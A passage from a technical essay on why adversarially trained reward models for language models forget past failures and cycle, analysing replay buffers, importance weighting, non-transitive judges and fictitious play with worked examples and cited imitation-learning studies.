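This reward model does forget by the measure defined earlier. When $w$ turns positive, long answers that once scored below the demonstration score above it. But a better memory would not help, because long answers score below the demonstration only when $w$ is negative, and short answers only when it is positive, so no value of $w$ puts both below it.

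Replaying old outputs to this linear reward model can even mislead the policy. Suppose half the negatives are copies of one stored answer with relative length $a$. The reward model's equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\tfrac12\big[\sigma(w\theta)\,\theta + \sigma(wa)\,a\big].$$

This is zero at $w = 0$ only if $\theta = -a$. Small oscillations around that point die out, but the policy's answers end up too short by as much as the stored answer was too long. This happens because a linear reward model can distinguish only averages, and the average of $a$ and $-a$ matches the experts' average. A buffer whose lengths averaged 0 would not cause this shift.

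Thanh-Tung and Tran replaced the linear discriminator with a small neural network that can peak at the real data point. When it trained only on the current fake, the best discriminator still sloped in one direction, so old fakes on the other side of the real point scored above it. The two players oscillated as before. Thanh-Tung and Tran then added one old fake from the other side to the training data. By iteration 10 the discriminator peaked at the real point, and the oscillation shrank to a small fluctuation that they attribute to the large learning rate of 0.1.

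This shows that forgetting can cause a cycle, because the network could represent the right answer all along and lacked only the data. It is also a very easy case for replay. In one dimension there are only two ways to be wrong, so a single stored example covers the one that is missing. Thanh-Tung and Tran warn that the number of samples needed to capture a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. A reward model for text might need only a few examples of each kind of failure the policy has produced, but that is a guess.

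It is also unclear how closely the Dirac-GAN resembles real training. Mescheder and colleagues say that this kind of instability occurs only when the real data occupy a thin slice of the space of possible outputs, and they cite proofs of local convergence for data that are spread out. A dataset with one demonstration per prompt looks more like a single point than a spread-out distribution. But a reward model shares its weights across thousands of prompts, which might reduce the instability.

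### When the judgements themselves are circular

A policy can also cycle because the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such judgements are *non-transitive*. A judge that compares outputs in pairs can make them, but a reward model that gives each output a single score can't while its weights are fixed. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a preference model that separates the two kinds of judgement. Its score for output $i$ against output $j$ is

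$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

The first part is an ordinary difference in rewards. In the second part, each output has a vector $v$, and the matrix $W$ makes the result change sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. Suppose three outputs have equal rewards and their vectors lie at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle. If $W$ is the simplest such matrix, each output beats the next by a score of 0.87, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. Raising the reward of any one output by more than 0.87 breaks the cycle, because that output then beats both of the others.

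A policy trained to beat its own previous version under such a judge would move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. Better memory in the judge would not prevent this cycle, because the judge already retains all three comparisons and applies them consistently.

Non-transitive judgements matter mainly when a method compares the policy's outputs with one another. Cai and colleagues' reward model instead compares the policy's answer with a demonstration. If each prompt has one demonstration, a frozen judge of this type gives each answer a single score, its chance of beating that demonstration, so it can't rank the answers in a circle.

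In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how common preference cycles are in language-model judges. They had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three other models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. After averaging over all prompts, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked. Both judges are old, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites later work that also found preference cycles in language-model judges.

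These rates suggest that circular judgements are a minor cause of cycling overall, but they may understate the effect during training. A policy's successive versions are usually close in quality, which is where GPT-4-Turbo did worst. Training also rewards answers prompt by prompt, so averaging over prompts gives less protection than it does in a ranking. Still, Huang and colleagues' results also point to a small effect, since allowing for circular preferences improved a two-billion-parameter model by 1.23% over an ordinary scalar reward on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

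Memory can still help the policy avoid cycling, even though it can't fix the judge. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. The game's rules never change, so the judge can't forget. The researchers counted cycles of three programs, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Training against a longer history of opponents reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. This works if some all-round strategy does well against the whole history. If every option loses to another, the best a policy can do is mix them.

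### Telling the causes apart

A developer can first check that old outputs have returned by sampling outputs from every saved policy on the same prompts, clustering them all together, and plotting each cluster's share over time. Cartlidge and Bullock did something similar with two populations that evolved to play rock–paper–scissors. They marked every generation in which one population's best player had a probability above 0.66 of choosing paper, or the other's had a probability above 0.66 of choosing rock. With simple players, the same sequence repeated about every 40 generations. More complex players went through a similar sequence at irregular intervals. When they removed selection, so that the populations drifted at random, the pattern disappeared.

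The next step is to score every policy checkpoint with every reward-model checkpoint. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) did this with 20 discriminators and 20 generators from a single GAN run. Each test also included real images, so a discriminator could not do well by calling everything fake. The goal was to track progress, and a chess-style rating still worked when pairs from distant points in training were skipped. A test for forgetting should keep those distant pairs.

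The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which a demonstration outscores the policy's output, where 50 is chance.

| | Policy 1 (refuses) | Policy 2 (pads) | Policy 3 (refuses) | Policy 4 (pads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model 1** | 95 | 30 | 94 | 31 |
| **Reward model 2** | 35 | 93 | 36 | 92 |
| **Reward model 3** | 94 | 38 | 95 | 36 |
| **Reward model 4** | 37 | 94 | 35 | 95 |

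The diagonal shows each reward model against the policy it has just trained on. Every value is above 90, and a training log records roughly these values, so the run looks healthy. The cells immediately to the right of the diagonal show that each new policy moved to outputs that the existing reward model scored above demonstrations. The cells below the diagonal show forgetting. Reward model 1 rejects policy 1's refusals 95% of the time, but reward model 2 rejects them only 35% of the time. The column for policy 3 shows that the policy returned to refusals. Reward model 1 would have rejected these, but policy 3 was trained using reward model 2, which did not.

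Real matrices are messier. *ShuttleArena* (2026) includes one for simulated badminton players that learned by playing against earlier versions of themselves. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but a player could be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. A matrix can also be misleading on its own. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots of this type. Ten had an irregular patchwork pattern, and none had the clean diagonal bands that regular cycling should produce. Their own populations produced a patchwork both when they cycled irregularly and when they drifted at random, so the clusters are needed to tell the two apart.

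Even a clear matrix does not show why the reward model stopped rejecting old failures, since the linear Dirac-GAN would produce much the same numbers as the table above. One way to find out is to train a new reward model on the stored outputs of all the policies at once. If it rejects them all, the original had enough capacity and lacked only the data, so replay should help. If it can't, the developer needs a more capable reward model as well as a buffer.

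Timing can also help show whether forgetting causes the cycle. During training, a developer can log the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of old negatives alongside its accuracy on current ones. If forgetting is the cause, accuracy on old refusals should fall before refusals return. If refusals return while that accuracy is still high, forgetting may not be the cause. The log should also record how often old refusals outscore current outputs, since that alone can bring refusals back.

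The most direct test is to run training with and without the buffer, using several random seeds. If the cycle stops only when the buffer is present, old negatives help, but this doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause. In the linear Dirac-GAN, the reward model could not reject both long and short answers, yet a stored answer still damped the oscillation by acting as a regulariser that pulled $w$ towards zero. A third run, without a buffer but with stronger regularisation of the reward model, would show whether damping alone is enough to stop the cycle.

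The test is simpler for a judge that compares outputs with one another. A frozen copy of the judge compares stored outputs from three checkpoints, two at a time. Because the frozen copy can't forget, any circle in its preferences comes from the judgements themselves. Each pair needs to appear in both orders, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first can produce circles for that reason alone.

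## What mixing old outputs into the negatives does to the reward

A developer who stores old outputs has to decide how much of each batch they should fill. Let $h(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of the stored outputs, and let the *history share* λ be the fraction of negatives that comes from them. The reward model then trains against the mixture

$$q = (1-\lambda)\,\pi + \lambda h.$$

The derivation of the optimum works as before with $q$ in place of $\pi$, so

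$$D^* = \frac{p_E}{p_E + q}, \qquad r = \log\frac{p_E}{q}.$$

Subtracting the latest-only reward $\log(p_E/\pi)$ leaves the effect of the history:

$$\log\frac{p_E}{q} - \log\frac{p_E}{\pi} = -\log\Big((1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{h}{\pi}\Big).$$

An output that the policy produces now but never produced before gains $\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ in reward (0.69 at λ = 0.5), which is the most any output can gain. The reward falls for outputs that the policy used to produce often and now rarely produces, and there is no limit to how far it can fall. Old negatives therefore push the policy away from its earlier outputs, whether or not those outputs were bad.

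### What the old negatives hold in place

Once the policy stops producing a failure, $p_E$ and $\pi$ are both close to zero there, so the latest-only optimum was effectively 0/0. The denominator now contains $\lambda h$, which stays positive as long as the buffer holds examples of that failure. In the lookup-table version of the reward model, the gradient for one entry gains a term $\lambda h D$, so training keeps lowering the failure's score even if the policy never produces it again.

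Suppose refusals make up 30% of the buffer, experts refuse once in a thousand prompts, and the policy now refuses once in a million. If the negatives come only from the latest policy, the optimal reward for a refusal is $\log(0.001/0.000001)$, or +6.9, but no reward model could learn this value from batches that almost never contain a refusal from the policy. If half the negatives come from the buffer (λ = 0.5), the optimal reward is $\log(0.001/0.15)$, or −5.0, and every batch contains refusals from which the reward model can learn it.

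Mixing in old outputs keeps the reward for old failures below the reward for demonstrations, but not necessarily below the reward for the current failure. Suppose the buffer is half refusals and half padded answers, the policy now pads every answer, and experts are equally unlikely to do either. At λ = 0.5, padded answers make up 75% of the negatives and refusals 25%, so the reward for a refusal is $\log 3$, or 1.10, higher than for a padded answer. At λ = 0.1, the gap is 2.94. The policy can still gain by going back to refusals, although the buffer limits how much.

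### Overshoot

The cost appears when the policy matches the experts. With history in the mixture, the reward is then no longer zero for every output.

Suppose experts use two good styles of answer, A and B, equally often, and the stored outputs are 90% A and 10% B. A policy that matches the experts also produces each style half the time. With λ = 0.5, half the negatives are stored outputs and half come from the current policy, so 70% are A and 30% are B. The reward is then $\log(0.5/0.7) = -0.34$ for A and $\log(0.5/0.3) = +0.51$ for B. The next update moves the policy towards B, even though the policy already matches the experts.

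If the buffer never changes, the policy stops moving when the mixture matches the experts, which happens at

$$\pi = \frac{p_E - \lambda h}{1-\lambda} = p_E - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(h - p_E).$$

In the example, the policy ends up at 10% A and 90% B, which is exactly as far from the experts as its past outputs were, but in the opposite direction.

| λ | Reward for A at the match | Reward for B at the match | Where the policy settles (A / B) |
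|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | +0.17 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.34 | +0.51 | 0.10 / 0.90 |

If $\lambda h$ exceeds $p_E$ for some output, the formula gives a negative probability, and the policy stops producing that output. This happens in the earlier example, where experts pad 20% of their answers and the original policy padded 60%. With λ = 0.5 and a buffer filled by the original policy, padded answers make up at least 30% of the negatives, which is more than the experts' 20%. The reward therefore penalises padding even when the policy never pads, so the policy never learns to pad in the cases where experts would.

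Lowering λ reduces the overshoot much more than it weakens the protection against old refusals. The overshoot is proportional to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so going from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts it by a factor of nine. The penalty on the old refusals depends only on the logarithm of λ, so it shrinks from −5.0 to −3.4.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if a group is half A and half B and the rewards have no noise, the advantages are −1 and +1 at every λ in the table except zero. A small λ moves the point where the push reverses closer to the right place, but it doesn't weaken the push before that point.

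### What refreshing the buffer changes

Real buffers change during training, and the replacement rule matters a lot. Suppose the policy moves all the way to its new resting point in each round. If the buffer holds only the previous round's outputs, each round multiplies the policy's error by $-\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. At λ = 0.2, the share of A goes from 0.9 to 0.4, then 0.525, then 0.494, and soon settles near 0.5. At λ = 0.5, it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. A short buffer that supplies a large share of the negatives can therefore cause cycling by itself, even if the reward model is optimal in every round.

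A buffer that keeps everything doesn't do this. After one round at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the stored outputs are half A and half B, and the policy settles at the match. But a long bad history takes many rounds to dilute. If the buffer starts with ten rounds at 0.9, the policy first overshoots to 0.10, then reaches only 0.41 after ten more rounds and 0.46 after twenty.

In online adversarial training, the policy changes only slightly between updates, so a sliding window of recent policies stays close to the current one. If successive policies differ by at most 0.1% in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs), a uniform window over the latest 100 policies differs from the current one by at most about 5%. A window this close to the current policy causes little distortion, but it also contains few of the failures that the policy abandoned long ago.

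### Importance weights

Statistics has a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. An *importance weight* multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the one that produced it. For stored outputs the weight is $\pi/h$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\Big[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{h(y \mid x)}\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\big],$$

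provided that the history includes everything the policy can produce. The corrected loss is exactly the latest-only loss. The overshoot disappears, but the memory goes with it. In the refusal example, each stored refusal gets a weight of one in 300,000. The correction makes old samples useful as extra data about the *current* policy, and removes the ones that a developer would keep for memory.

Importance weighting is also unstable for long text. A program can calculate the ratio exactly from the language model's token probabilities, but the ratio for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios. If each token is 1.02 times as likely under the current policy as under the old one, a response of 500 tokens gets a weight of about 20,000. At 0.98 per token, the weight is about 1/24,000. Real ratios vary from token to token and partly cancel, but if their logarithms vary independently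 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a thousand stored responses of this length still carry only about as much information as seven unweighted ones. Hidden reasoning makes the problem worse because the program has to weight the whole sequence, including tokens outside the reward model's input.

Dividing by the full mixture $q$ instead of $h$ keeps the weights from exploding, since $\pi/q$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$. Outputs the policy has stopped producing still get almost no weight.

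### Weights that keep the memory

A different choice of target avoids this. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) describes a method for robot arms that keeps every trajectory the robot has ever produced. It learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In terms of a reward $r_\phi$ and the $k$ policies that produced the samples, each sample has the weight

$$w(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(r_\phi(y)\big)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(y)}.$$

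The denominator of each output's weight is its average density over all past policies. The numerator depends on the current reward, not the current policy, because the target is the policy that would be optimal for that reward, as in Cai and colleagues' derivation. If the score of an old failure drifts up by 5, its weight grows by a factor of about 148 (e^5), and the next updates push the score back down.

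Earlier methods had dropped the weights, and *Guided Cost Learning* reports that doing so fails to recover good costs. On a toy task with a known answer, recovering the true distribution required the weights. With small batches, however, the objective often became unbounded unless the program added demonstrations to the background samples. Finn and colleagues explain that the estimate's variance can be very high when the samples miss trajectories that have low cost under the current cost function. For a language model, the numerator of each weight would be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$, so a weak KL penalty would make the weights extreme. Computing the denominator would require running every saved policy on every stored output.

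Finn and colleagues also show that this method is equivalent to a GAN with an unusual discriminator. If the program can calculate the density $q$ of the negatives, it can build that density into the formula and leave the network to learn only a function $f$:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + q}.$$

The optimum is $e^f = p_E$, whatever $q$ is. The policy then maximises $f - \log\pi$, which is constant across outputs when the policy matches the experts. In principle, the old negatives still keep $f$ low on failures the policy has abandoned, but without causing the overshoot.

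The formula only works if its density matches the distribution of the actual negatives. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses the current policy's density $\pi$ but mixes older samples into the negatives, and *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) does the same with a replay buffer. If the mixed negatives have density $q$, the optimal $f$ is $\log p_E + \log(\pi/q)$, and the policy's reward is again $\log(p_E/q)$, with the same overshoot as before.

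With text, the size of the log-density is another problem. If tokens average a log-probability of −1, a 500-token answer has a log-density of about −500. The function $f$ has to reproduce that number, and a 1% error would be as large as the entire penalty on the old refusals.

### Replay in imitation learning

Researchers in robot imitation learning have used old negatives since at least 2016, but seldom to keep the reward from forgetting. The exception is AIRL, a method from Fu and colleagues that trains the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. They explain that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch, and that the older samples somewhat reduce this effect.

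If the 20 iterations contribute equally, λ is about 0.95 and the multiplier in the overshoot formula is 19. Fu and colleagues still report results close to GAIL's on four standard control tasks. This is probably because their reinforcement-learning algorithm limits the size of each policy update, so 20 successive policies don't differ much.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) also trained new policies on the finished reward, which is closer to a test of memory. After a reward was learned from a four-legged robot, two of the robot's legs were disabled and a new policy was trained on that reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A rival method with the same 20-iteration buffer scored about −44, but it had also done poorly on the original task. There was no run without the buffer, so we can't tell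 how much of AIRL's success came from it.

#### Fewer interactions with the environment

Most other work kept old samples to avoid collecting as many new ones. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) trained the discriminator on the entire replay buffer, which the paper describes as a mixture of all the policies that appeared during training. It gives the importance-weighted loss but leaves the weights out in training, because the densities are hard to estimate and weighting might give the updates high variance. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) does the same.

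GAIL can need as many as 25 million environment steps. With four demonstrations per task, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) outperformed GAIL on every task within the first million steps, and it reduced the number of interactions by an average factor of ten. Only part of this gain in sample efficiency can come from the negatives, because DAC also switched to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old samples to train the policy, changed how rewards work at the end of an episode, and penalised the discriminator's gradients. Kostrikov and colleagues did not compare negatives from the full buffer with negatives from only the latest policy while holding the rest fixed, or test whether the discriminator still rejected old behaviour.

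It is a little surprising that DAC works at all, because as the buffer grows, the current policy's share of it approaches zero and the reward approaches $\log(p_E/h)$, which hardly depends on what the policy does now. In the example with styles A and B, the best response is to produce only B until B makes up half the buffer, and then to switch to A. The buffer would come to match the experts while no single policy did, as in fictitious play. This may not matter for robots, because one good action per situation is usually enough, but it probably would matter for a language model meant to reproduce the variety in expert writing.

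*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) works out when training still converges with uncorrected old samples. The algorithm takes $K$ updates and trains the reward on samples from the $N$ most recent policies, weighted equally. Two error terms in the bound depend on $N$. The distribution-shift error grows in proportion to $N-1$, because older policies differ more from the current one, while the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, because there is more data. If the policy moves in small enough steps, training converges as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$.

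The tests used simple navigation tasks in rooms of three sizes. With a window of $N = 32$, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions in every room. With only the latest samples, it needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more in the others. Windows longer than 32 helped little more. On three simulated walking and running tasks, every window with $N > 1$ outperformed training on only the latest samples, though the best length varied without a clear pattern.

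This is the cleanest evidence that old negatives help, because only the window length changed. But it doesn't show much about whether they prevent forgetting. The reward in the main proof is a lookup table, which can't forget, so the theoretical benefit comes entirely from having more data. The guarantee also covers only windows on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ updates, where $K$ is the total number of updates. For 10,000 updates, that is about 100, or the last 1% of training. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues note that keeping all the samples also works in practice, although their proof doesn't cover it.

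Language-model training has less to gain from this kind of efficiency, because the policy update requires fresh outputs anyway. The main reasons to use historical negatives for text are therefore to prevent forgetting or to stabilize training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, keeps old reasoning traces for stability, because they broaden the training distribution and make it change less from one update to the next.

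#### Putting history on both sides

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, object that DAC does not guarantee a match with the expert, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy. Their method, ValueDICE, adds the same stored samples to the positives and the negatives. With a share α of replayed data on each side, the implied reward is

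$$r = \log\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p_E + \alpha h}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha h}.$$

When $\pi = p_E$, the two sides are identical and the reward is zero everywhere for any α below 1. They used α = 0.1.

The overshoot disappears, along with the penalty on failures the policy has abandoned. If neither the experts nor the policy refuse, the formula reduces to $\alpha h/\alpha h$ and the reward for refusing is exactly zero. The table compares the optimal rewards for a policy that already matches the experts, with a history share of 0.5 for methods that use history.

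| Output | Experts and policy | History | Latest-only negatives | History in the negatives | History on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.51 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | lowest possible | 0 |

A defined value of zero is still better than an undefined one because it stops the score from drifting up, but it doesn't push the policy away from refusals. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson added the replayed samples for a different reason. A few demonstrations cover few situations, and a robot that strays from them needs to learn how to get back.

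With one demonstration per task, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every simulated robot except a two-legged walker. With ten, it learned faster than DAC on every task, but directly copying the expert's actions also reached expert performance with that many demonstrations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the replayed samples either, because ValueDICE also replaces the separate reward and reinforcement-learning steps with a single objective.

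#### Making the mixture the product

In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) similarly object that DAC's discriminator compares the expert with an evenly weighted mixture of every policy so far. Their method, AILBoost, keeps a mixture but changes the weights. Each new policy enters with a weight of 0.05, and all the older weights shrink by 5%, so a policy's weight halves in about 14 rounds. AILBoost also changes the final result by returning the whole collection of policies. For each episode, it picks one policy at random, according to the weights, and runs it from start to finish.

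This makes the overshoot harmless, because the developer deploys the mixture, which the discriminator pushes towards the expert. A language-model developer could do the same by answering each prompt with a randomly chosen checkpoint, but would have to store many models and accept that some answers come from worse ones.

On five simulated control tasks with three random seeds each, AILBoost had higher average scores than DAC. But its chance of beating DAC on a randomly chosen task was only about 50%, so the advantage came from large gains on some tasks. The two methods also updated their discriminators on different schedules, which Chang and colleagues call one of the core differences. Chang and colleagues tried five weights for new policies, from 0.95 down to 0.05, and chose 0.05, which retains the most history. That fits the idea that keeping a long history does no harm when the goal is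 the mixture of policies itself, but nobody in this line of work measured whether the discriminator retained anything it had learned earlier.

### Old negatives that are too easy

A stored refusal soon has almost no effect on the reward model's training. In the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a negative's score is proportional to $D$. If a refusal's log-odds score is −6, $D$ is about 0.0025, and the gradient is about 200 times smaller than for a current output that the reward model can't tell from a demonstration. At λ = 0.5, half the negatives barely change the reward model.

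The near-zero gradient from easy negatives is mostly acceptable for preventing forgetting. If the refusal's score drifts up, $D$ rises and the gradient returns, so these negatives have little effect until they are needed. They still use computation, and they leave room for fewer current outputs in each batch, which the reward model needs to learn subtle differences.

Easy negatives can also disrupt other parts of training that rely on the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reward model rejects every old output but only 55% of current ones. Its accuracy on an even mixture of the two is about 78%, which looks good. A gate like the one Bou and colleagues used, which skips updates when accuracy is too high, could then stop training even though the reward model is barely better than chance on current outputs. The gate should measure accuracy on current outputs alone.

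The reward model can also overfit to stored outputs. A stored output may appear in dozens of batches, while a current one usually appears in only one, and a large reward model can lower its loss by memorising the outputs it sees repeatedly. Kostrikov and colleagues added their gradient penalty partly because a discriminator trained on replayed samples can easily overfit. Arnob added the same penalty after finding that the discriminator could separate demonstrations from policy outputs within a few iterations, although a small set of demonstrations can cause such rapid separation without any replay.

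One remedy is to replay only the old outputs that the current reward model scores highest. These contribute the most gradient, but some of them score highly because they are good, and using those as negatives trains the reward model to score good outputs lower.

### Good old outputs labelled as bad

The buffer contains both good and bad past outputs, and training labels them all as negatives. Training on only the latest outputs also labels good ones as negatives, but the label matters less over time because a good output gets zero reward once the policy produces it as often as experts do. A stored output keeps its negative label until it leaves the buffer.

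The harm depends on how many good answers a prompt has. If a multiplication problem has one right answer and experts always give it, then $p_E = 1$ and the reward for that answer is $-\log q$, which can't be negative however many correct answers the buffer contains. Wrong answers still score far lower. In open-ended writing, where many answers are good, the buffer can penalize some of them. In the example with styles A and B, answers in style A were good but got a lasting penalty, because the policy had used that style too often in the past and the buffer still contained those outputs.

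The overshoot comes entirely from stored outputs that experts also produce, so a possible remedy is to store only failures that experts never produce. Then, when the policy matches the experts, $q = (1-\lambda)p_E$ for every output that experts produce, so all of those outputs earn the same reward, $\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$, as they should. The failures earn far less, and there is no overshoot at any λ below 1.

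*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for robots that sorts samples into two replay buffers instead of treating them all alike. On many control tasks, it outperformed several adversarial methods that reuse old samples. But it also drops adversarial training, so the result doesn't show what sorting alone would achieve.

For text, sorting requires a judge of quality, and developers train on demonstrations because they lack one. Simple rules may be enough to find obvious failures such as refusals, empty answers and endless repetition, but these are the failures a large pretrained reward model is least likely to forget. Subtle failures are harder to separate from good answers, so for them a developer has to accept some overshoot and keep λ small.

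## Training against past opponents: fictitious play and populations

Training a reward model on a buffer that weights all past policy outputs equally applies fictitious play to one side, the reward model. Brown (1949), in *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, proposed the rule for computing solutions to large games, and published it under its present name in 1951. Brown described two statisticians who know no game theory and who each play the move that is "best against past history", meaning the mix of the opponent's moves so far.

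Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. The payoff guaranteed by each player's average mixture converges to the value of the game, the most that player can secure against a perfect opponent. The proof covers players who move in turn, as in Brown's version, and players who move at the same time, which Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, describes as the usual version in later work.

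### Matching pennies, round by round

The table shows the rule applied to the earlier game of matching pennies, which the policy wins if it avoids the penalty. The policy moves first in each round, and a player facing a tie repeats its last move.

| Round | Policy produces | Policy's total (A / B) | Reward model penalises | Penalty total (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 / 0 | A | 1 / 0 |
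| 2 | B | 1 / 1 | A | 2 / 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 / 2 | B | 2 / 1 |
| 4 | B | 1 / 3 | B | 2 / 2 |
| 5 | B | 1 / 4 | B | 2 / 3 |
| 6 | A | 2 / 4 | B | 2 / 4 |
| 7 | A | 3 / 4 | B | 2 / 5 |
| 8 | A | 4 / 4 | B | 2 / 6 |
| 9 | A | 5 / 4 | A | 3 / 6 |

The policy's first run of B lasts 4 rounds, the next run of A lasts 8, and each later run is 4 rounds longer than the one before. The policy's overall share of A is 20% after round 5, 69% after round 13, 36% after round 25 and 61% after round 41. After 9,941 rounds it is 50.7%, but the policy has just produced A 280 times in a row. The policy never stops switching between A and B, even though its average settles. As Berger notes, the players' moves could settle only on an equilibrium in which each player uses a single option, and matching pennies has none.

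Convergence is also slow. The error here shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds, rather than the $1/n$ Brown conjectured, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A guarantee of this kind is of little use to a developer who runs three rounds of training.

### The reward model as one of the players

The argument that replaying old outputs amounts to fictitious play has five steps:

1. The reward model and the policy play a zero-sum game. The reward model's payoff is $V(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)]$, and the policy's is $-V$.
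2. $V$ is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the average payoff against $n$ past policies equals the payoff against their average, $\bar\pi_n$.
3. Outputs stored in equal numbers from each policy are samples from $\bar\pi_n$. A reward model trained to its optimum on them makes the best response to that average, $D_n = p_E/(p_E + \bar\pi_n)$.
4. The policy makes its best response to the average of all past reward models.
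5. The average policy $\bar\pi_n$ then converges to $p_E$, and $D_n$ converges to ½.

*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula in step 3 and proves step 5 for GANs. Ordinary reward training skips step 4 because the policy trains only against the latest reward model.

In matching pennies, average play settles even if only one side trains against the other's history. Suppose the reward model penalises whichever answer is more common in the policy's history, and the policy responds only to the current penalty. The policy then avoids the penalty every round, but the counts of the two answers never differ by more than one, so after $n$ rounds each answer's share is within $1/n$ of half. *Approximating the Solution*, a textbook section on fictitious play, has an exercise on a similar game, in which a player who can predict a fictitious player gets the best available payoff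 in every round and still ends up using each option as often as the equilibrium requires.

The reward model loses every round in this example because it commits fully to whichever answer leads. Researchers in online learning call this rule *follow-the-leader*. *Follow-the-regularised-leader* adds a term $R$ that discourages extreme choices:

$$D_{n+1} = \arg\min_D \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_t(D) + \frac{1}{\eta} R(D)\Big],$$

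where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss against the outputs of policy $t$, and $\eta$ sets how weak the regularisation is. Without $R$, this is just training to the optimum on an equally weighted buffer. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, who apply fictitious play to language-model fine-tuning, cite proofs that a smoothed version of fictitious play is a case of this rule. It is also the rule that Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed can circle forever when both players use it.

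Smoothing limits what the policy can gain. Suppose the reward model penalises A with probability $\sigma(0.1\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the policy's lead of A over B. While $\Delta$ stays between −1 and 1, that probability is between 47.5% and 52.5%, and the policy gains at most 0.05 per round instead of 1. Weight decay and early stopping may have a similar effect on a neural reward model, but the correspondence is loose.

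### How well the premises hold

Fictitious play can fail outside zero-sum games. Berger cites an example by Shapley with three options per player in which the averages never converge. Language-model policies usually maximise $D$, $\log D$ or the log-odds. None of these is the exact negative of the reward model's payoff, so the game is not zero-sum. All three rank outputs in the same order as the exact negative would, so a policy without a KL penalty would put all its probability on the same highest-scoring output in every case. With a KL penalty, the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the choice of function changes the policy.

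With a KL penalty on the policy, the policy's and reward model's payoffs no longer sum to zero. But the penalty depends only on the policy, so adding the same amount to the reward model's payoff makes the two payoffs sum to zero again without changing the reward model's best choice. The penalty can still move the equilibrium away from the experts and towards the reference model.

Step 3 requires a reward model trained to its optimum. Round-based training can come fairly close, whereas online training may take only one gradient step per batch. *A Weakened Form of Fictitious Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (2000) studies a version of fictitious play in which players need not make the best choice at each stage. An exact best response would badly damage the policy. Ge and colleagues give the example of a GAN whose data are 25% ones and 75% zeros, where each best-responding generator produces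 only ones or only zeros. Language model developers deliberately keep the policy from reaching an exact best response by using small steps and a KL penalty.

### The average policy and the last checkpoint

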